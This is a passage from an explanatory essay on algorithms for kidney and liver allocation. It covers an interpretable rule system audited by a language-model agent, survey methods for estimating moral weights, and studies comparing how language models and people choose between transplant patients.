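XGBoost's predictions are hard for doctors to inspect, so Pollack and colleagues built a second system, the Arbitrator, from rules that people can read. Some rules come from a single decision tree and 80 more from a larger collection of trees. One pair of rules covers kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5 per cent, extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels. Hospitals accepted about 3 to 7 per cent of these early, so the system diverts them.

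A rule gives an answer only if its 99 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above or below the two-thirds threshold. The Arbitrator acts if both sets of rules agree, or if one gives an answer and the other gives none. It defers the remaining kidneys to a human expert. In the test, XGBoost was used in place of the expert.

| Basis for the decision | Kidneys | Share | Decisions that fitted the actual outcome |
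|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules agreed | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the single tree gave an answer | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the other rules gave an answer | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4% |

The rules therefore gave an answer for 93.5 per cent of the kidneys, though not always the right one. When only the single tree gave an answer, it was right little more than half the time. XGBoost was right more often than that, even on the kidneys the rules deferred. Requiring both sets of rules to agree would have deferred about 21 per cent of kidneys instead of 6.5 per cent, and reduced the average penalty for errors by about 5 per cent.

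The published error rates imply that the whole system, including XGBoost's decisions on deferred kidneys, would have correctly diverted about 5,570 kidneys, needlessly diverted about 2,400, and left about 1,880 hard-to-place kidneys on the match run. This means 37 per cent of the test kidneys would have gone out of sequence. In 2024 one in five of all organs did, and that was enough to prompt HRSA to intervene. A higher β would have led to fewer diversions from the same predictions.

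### A language model checks the rules

Pollack and colleagues asked an OpenAI Codex agent based on GPT-6 to compare 113 rules with medical evidence, instead of assuming that hospitals' past decisions were correct. The agent selected 18 research papers, a monitoring report and a clinical guideline, and developed its own criteria for judging the rules. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight.

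All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the match run when the original rules would divert them. One covers kidneys with a KDPI of at most 43.5 per cent from donors who had very high creatinine and did not die from lack of oxygen. Hospitals accepted only about 16 to 53 per cent of these kidneys early. The agent cited studies suggesting that transplanted kidneys with this kind of sudden injury do not necessarily fail sooner.

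Those studies may show that hospitals should accept more of these kidneys, but the hospitals at the front of the match run may keep refusing them. Leaving the kidneys on the match run could then waste organs that would have worked well. Evidence that the kidneys are good might even strengthen the case for sending them quickly to a hospital that will use them. The audit is more useful for identifying refusals that hospitals should reconsider than for deciding where to send the kidneys in the meantime.

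Doctors can review 113 rules much more easily than 21,574 separate decisions. Pollack and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the rules need a fuller clinical review. They had told the agent to prioritize rules based on creatinine, which partly explains why the proposed reversals are concentrated among injured kidneys.

### What past records cannot test

The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 discarded test kidneys with a KDPI below 85 per cent. Pollack and colleagues suggest that at least that many patients could have received a kidney, and that about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys discarded in 2023 might have been candidates for rescue. These figures are upper limits on what flagging could achieve, because the records show that hospitals refused the kidneys but not that another hospital would have accepted them sooner. The Arbitrator also has no method for choosing where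 to send a diverted kidney.

Where hard-to-place kidneys are sent affects fairness as well as waste. Pollack and colleagues cite research that found socioeconomic differences among the recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys. A system could identify hard-to-place kidneys accurately and still increase inequality if organisations sent them to the hospitals they already favoured.

Using the system would also change the behaviour it predicts. Hospitals might refuse more kidneys on the ordinary list if they expected to get them through a faster route, or they might distrust any kidney the computer had flagged. Even without such a system, early acceptance fell from 71.8 per cent in 2016–2019 to 57.8 per cent in 2023–2025. The models include the year of recovery, but this is not enough to predict how behaviour will change next. A trial could measure whether more patients received working kidneys,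 which patients lost their turn and how human experts handled the deferred cases.

### Choosing what to predict

Public explanations of the UK liver score emphasise its inputs. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the *target*, the quantity a model predicts, often matters more for fairness. Removing age from the inputs would raise Nadia's rank if her other results matched Frank's, because the models would then predict the same survival for both. But the score would still not count her life after the fifth year, and it would no longer reflect Frank's higher risk of dying soon.

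A longer horizon would count more of her gain but would rely on more speculative forecasts. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest deciding what age distribution of recipients is acceptable and then maximising benefit within that limit. This resembles the method Bertsimas and colleagues had proposed for kidneys, and it requires someone to defend the chosen distribution openly.

The choice of training records can have moral consequences too. Pollack and colleagues' models learn which kidneys hospitals refuse, whatever the reason. If hospitals avoid a sound kidney because its transplant might hurt their performance figures, an accurate model will predict the refusal and recommend skipping the patients at the front of the list. Those patients lose a good organ because of their hospitals' caution. A model that predicted how well kidneys work after transplant would rate that organ more highly,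 but it could be trained only on kidneys that some hospital had accepted.

Narayanan and colleagues also argue that predictive systems push institutions towards utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most total good, because total benefit is easier to calculate than what each person deserves. The liver specialist in the *Financial Times* investigation said that patients found the age bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with their disease or developed it as children. The UK score does not take that argument into account.

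An allocation rule can use predictions without maximising benefit, as US kidney allocation does. It uses predicted patient survival only for the best fifth of kidneys, and combines it with other criteria. On the UK's main liver list, predicted benefit alone determines the order of compatible patients. A moral claim that the two survival models leave out can therefore affect that order only if someone changes the rule.

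## Learning moral weights from people's choices

Some researchers have tried to estimate the weights in an allocation formula by asking members of the public to choose between two hypothetical patients. Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who study ethics and AI, co-wrote the kidney study that began this work and four later studies that found problems with the method.

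### From choices to points

The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each patient a positive score *p* and assumes that the chance of a respondent choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three patients. Of 100 respondents, 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. Only the ratios between scores matter, so *a* can be given a score of 1. The best fit then gives *b* 0.57 and *c* 0.40. These scores predict votes of 64, 71 and 59, close to the real ones.

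To find out what each fact about a patient contributes, analysts replace the score with a weighted sum. They write *p* as *e*^*s*, where *s* adds up the patient's ratings multiplied by weights. The model then becomes:

ln[P(*i* over *j*) / P(*j* over *i*)] = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The sum *s* has the same form as the OPTN's points total, but its weights come from a survey. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents choose a patient who has waited one year longer than an otherwise identical patient, and 75 per cent choose a patient with two fewer HLA-DR mismatches. The weight is then ln(60/40), or 0.41, for the extra year and ln(75/25), or 1.10, for the two fewer mismatches. If a year of waiting is worth one point, avoiding two mismatches is worth 2.7 points, compared with 2 in the 2014 table.

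In the earlier example, Anna had waited three years and had no mismatches, while Ben had waited four and a half years and had two. With the surveyed weights, Anna scores 5.7 points and Ben scores 4.5. The model also predicts that 62 per cent of people would choose Anna, which gives a measure of disagreement that the OPTN's points do not.

### The kidney exchange study

Freedman and colleagues worked on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, received 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5.

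The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average.

Freedman and colleagues fitted the scores twice, once with a separate score for each patient and once with a single weight for each attribute. In the second version, a patient effectively loses 2.42 points for being 70, 2.03 for heavy drinking and 1.23 for the cancer.

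| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 0 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | −1.23 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | −2.03 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | −2.42 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer | 44% | −3.26 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | −3.65 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | −4.45 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer | 6% | −5.68 |

Under these weights, a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily ranks just ahead of a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, and about 60 per cent of respondents would agree with that order. If the younger patient also has cancer, the order reverses. The survey used only two ages, so it cannot show how many points a 50-year-old should lose.

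The researchers' algorithm first found the largest number of transplants that the available swaps allowed, and used the scores only to choose between equally large solutions. They had never asked people whether saving two patients of one kind was better than saving three of another, so they thought it would be wrong to use the scores to decide that. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients received a kidney with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured kind of patient received one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this effect was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

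The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order. Using the scores only to break ties therefore avoids the most doubtful part of the method, which is treating the gaps between scores as moral quantities. Freedman and colleagues warn that the top patient's score is more than four times the next one's because so few respondents disagreed, and that this does not make the patient's life four times as important. The gaps would matter a great deal in a formula for deceased donors' kidneys, where points for one criterion are traded off against years of waiting.

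Cases in which attributes conflict reduce this problem because respondents must reveal what they would give up. In defence of the general approach, Freedman and colleagues argued that programming a computer with an ethical theory means choosing one of many disputed theories, while training it on raw human judgements may teach it prejudices that people themselves reject. If people first name the relevant attributes, race stays out of the patient descriptions and the result is readable. They presented the study as a proof of concept and said that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

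### When people would rather not choose

Freedman and colleagues made respondents pick one of two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of also letting people answer "flip a coin". They gave 15 kidney cases to a group of 60 people who had to pick a patient and a group of 62 who could also choose the coin flip.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
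|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

When people had to choose between two patients, the less popular patient got 17 per cent of the votes. When people could also ask for a coin flip, that patient's share was 11 per cent if the coin votes are discarded and 23 per cent if they are split equally, as the common assumption that coin flippers are indifferent would imply. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin flip would have chosen the more popular patient about 70 per cent of the time when forced, which suggests that they leaned one way but did not think the difference should settle who got the kidney.

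This matters most for small differences. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin if they can. If 90 per cent of forced choices went to the lighter drinker, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair would put the patients 2.2 points apart, which is more than Freedman and colleagues' respondents subtracted for five drinks a day.

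In a second study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for the coin flips, including that the patients seemed too similar, or that both seemed so deserving that respondents didn't want to refuse either. No explanation fitted everyone. Similarity was the best explanation for 29 of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, and reluctance to refuse either patient was the best for 22.

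In the method's defence, people generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, whichever explanation the researchers assumed. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what people value than of how large a difference should decide a case. If people want a coin flip between roughly equal patients, the complete lives system that Persad and colleagues proposed would provide one by using a lottery, whereas under the US formula a single day of waiting can decide between them.

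### People who change their answers

Most surveys ask each question once, so they cannot show whether a person would give the same answer next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated six cases over ten sessions in two weeks. They hid these cases among others and changed the order of the patients and facts each time. They analysed responses from 52 people in the larger of their two studies.

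In one difficult case, patient A would gain 10 years from the kidney, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Respondents chose A 53 per cent of the time. On average, each person departed from their usual answer in about 14 per cent of the repetitions, compared with less than 1 per cent in the easy cases, where almost everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 respondents gave the same answers throughout.

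Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers, since they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar totals. Those close cases are also the most useful for estimating the weights, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

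Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers a session, since models fitted to an invented respondent who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

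In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Some relied on fewer facts in later sessions. The answers and fitted models of 153 participants were less stable than was typical of the group, and the importance of different facts shifted considerably between sessions. Models fitted to these participants made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than models of the most stable participants.

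The Bradley–Terry model can accommodate some of these changes in people's choices, because it treats every choice as partly random and predicts the most changes in close cases, which is where they occurred. If the randomness is the same for all criteria, it shrinks their weights in proportion and leaves the exchange rates between them unchanged. Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey may be adequate when people's preferences are clear or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is enough, but they don't think it is enough for deciding who gets a kidney.

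Averaging does not help if people's values are changing. Someone who uses fewer facts in the fifth session may be tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the late ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell fatigue from reflection by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

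### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about those reasons. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which facts should matter and then decided three cases aloud.

Some participants' reasoning closely resembled the OPTN's formula. One counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. But half the participants used thresholds or other scales that a constant weight per unit cannot represent. Some thought having children mattered but that two children should count no more than one. Several gave waiting time little weight until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them patients live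 an average of 5 to 10 years on dialysis.

The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Two participants counted dependents only if the children or the patient was young. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. An additive formula with one weight per fact can't represent these interactions.

People also made the same choice for different reasons, and in a survey their answers would look identical. In one version of the difficult case used in the interviews, A would gain 10 years and B would gain 20, and 12 of the 20 participants chose A. One chose A because 10 more years would let a parent raise a child to adulthood, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another thought the other facts cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer.

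Four participants changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their views, and six were unsure of some judgements. One participant had said that ability to work should be irrelevant, then used it in a real comparison as a sign of quality of life. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and people's explanations may not describe how they decided. The interviews do show that ordinary respondents use forms of reasoning that the standard model excludes.

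Analysts can add thresholds and combinations to a points system, as the OPTN did in 2014, but each addition requires more survey answers to estimate. McElfresh and colleagues fitted their models to 20 answers per person. A neural network that could represent thresholds and combinations predicted the typical person's forced choices no better than their best additive models did. With only as many answers as an ordinary survey collects, a simple formula may therefore predict choices about as well as a complex one, even if it misdescribes people's reasoning.

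Keswani and colleagues suggest combining points with explicit rules and adding short interviews to surveys. For a policy that applies to everyone, they also suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue until they can agree on a proposal. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea of following a computer's answer without "regret or guilt", which is close to what Robinson called a moral anaesthetic.

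### How language models choose

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, will answer the same questions without a survey. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared nine models released in 2024 and 2025 with the human data from these studies. They gave each model 14 pairs of patients, 60 times each. In nine pairs the patients differed only in age, drinking or number of dependents, and the other five involved trade-offs.

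The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, but not on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o preferred patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with human choices when age or drinking also differed.

Different people's answers also varied far more than a single model's answers did. Across the 14 cases, 17.3 per cent of human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's answers.

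Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models Freedman and colleagues' eight patients. People generally gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, but would choose a healthy 70-year-old who drank little over a 30-year-old who drank more and was in poorer health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, so no combination of other facts could outweigh that one attribute. In the difficult cases from Boerstler and colleagues' research, the models often disagreed with the majority of people. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time.

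When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip, the models seldom used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, but still much less than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference.

Some critics think it is unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with the answers of many people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or agency would question one system repeatedly, so patients would face that system's pattern of answers. This is a fair reply, though consistency is not a fault in itself, since the OPTN's formula also gives the same answer every time and patients would object if it didn't. But people argued over the formula's priorities before anyone applied them, whereas nobody decided that Llama 3.3 should treat drinking as the most important criterion.

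The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 human choices from McElfresh and colleagues' second study. This raised the share of forced choices that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 58 to 77 per cent. The models' preferences on drinking and dependents moved towards those of the human respondents, and the models began to use the coin. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, predicted 78 per cent of the forced choices, so the fine-tuned language models were no more accurate, and they are much harder to inspect.

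### What newer models do

Newer models may not share the reluctance to flip a coin. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each case, one patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet that might have contributed to their kidney disease, and the other did not. People and models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost equally, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide by behaviour. If anything, extended reasoning made the models more likely to choose at random.

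These cases emphasised blame, while the earlier ones only listed facts about each patient, so the change may reflect the questions as well as the models. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar tendency in another area of medicine. When principles of medical ethics conflicted, all 11 models tested chose justice most often, and they usually interpreted it as equal distribution rather than priority for the patients in greatest need.

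Inferring a set of weights from a model's answers assumes that the answers follow some order. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, or no set of scores can represent its choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-5.2, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. The models repeatedly chose the worse of two violations of moral principles, using seven principles such as fairness and loyalty.

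Each of the five models faced 12 sets of comparisons. A model's choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but it followed that ranking firmly in only 8. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and following it firmly in 6. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or where it broke down. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five seemed to have a neat hierarchy, and the four hierarchies were nearly the same.

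Extended reasoning might have made the models' answers steadier, but the researchers did not use it, and none of the cases concerned kidneys. Their finding about averages applies more widely. Weights estimated from pooled answers can look orderly even if the individual answers are not, so analysts should check those answers for consistency before fitting the weights.

### Surveyed and legislated weights

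Surveyed weights and the OPTN's weights differ in whose judgements count. Doctors made up most of the committee that wrote the 2014 rules, and the patients who influenced it had heard about the process and could take part. A survey can reach people whom no doctor has referred for a transplant and count their answers equally, but so far the respondents have been online volunteers with no direct stake in the answer. Pooling their choices can also hide a minority's view, while a small group with a strong argument can sometimes persuade a committee. Robinson argues for participation partly because people change one another's minds in meetings, which cannot happen when each person answers a survey alone for seven minutes.

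The two approaches also differ in which attributes may count. The surveys all include drinking and dependents, and some also include past crimes and expected working hours. The US formula uses none of these, though hospitals can consider a patient's drinking when they decide whom to list. Counting dependents or working hours in the formula would bring back the judgements of social worth that Seattle's dialysis committee made.

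Respondents' support for a criterion does not make it lawful or fair. A rule that took points from 70-year-olds because survey respondents preferred younger patients would face the same objection as the OPTN's age band, with less evidence about survival to support it. Researchers can prevent a model from using an attribute directly by leaving it out of the survey, but then they have made the moral decision themselves. The newer language models that refused to penalise patients for past behaviour came closer to US policy than the human majority did, so training them to match survey answers on this issue would move them away from that policy.

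If an analyst fits an additive formula to survey responses, the resulting weights show the reason for a ranking as clearly as the OPTN's do. A patient could learn that they had lost 2.03 points for heavy drinking. The weights would not show why heavy drinking loses that many points, because respondents may have meant to punish past conduct or to predict whether the new kidney would last. The OPTN publishes arguments for its choices, even if some of its numbers were compromises. A language model has no table of weights to consult. It can produce a justification for each choice, but reversing the order of the options may change the choice.

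*Contesting a weight* is easiest when somebody is responsible for it. Patients and doctors can tell the OPTN that 4 points for past donors is too many, and the OPTN can change the number, as it did with the lung score's points for blood group O. Someone who objects to a weight learned from a survey can criticise the sample or the wording, and McElfresh and colleagues' results show how much the wording matters. But if the survey was sound, the only answer to someone who calls the weight unjust is that most respondents disagreed. An official would need authority to overrule the respondents to change the weight, and would then be setting it by hand.

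If a language model ranked patients, it would be unclear whom they should complain to. They could ask the agency to change the model's instructions or the company to retrain it, but neither the agency nor the company could adjust the weight of one criterion and be sure that the other weights would stay the same. The company might also replace the model with a version that ranks patients differently, without anyone having voted for the change.

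A survey can inform a committee without replacing it, as the OPTN's public comparison exercise did in 2021. If most respondents would flip a coin between two patients, the committee might narrow the gap between the patients' scores, but it would still have to defend the number it chose.
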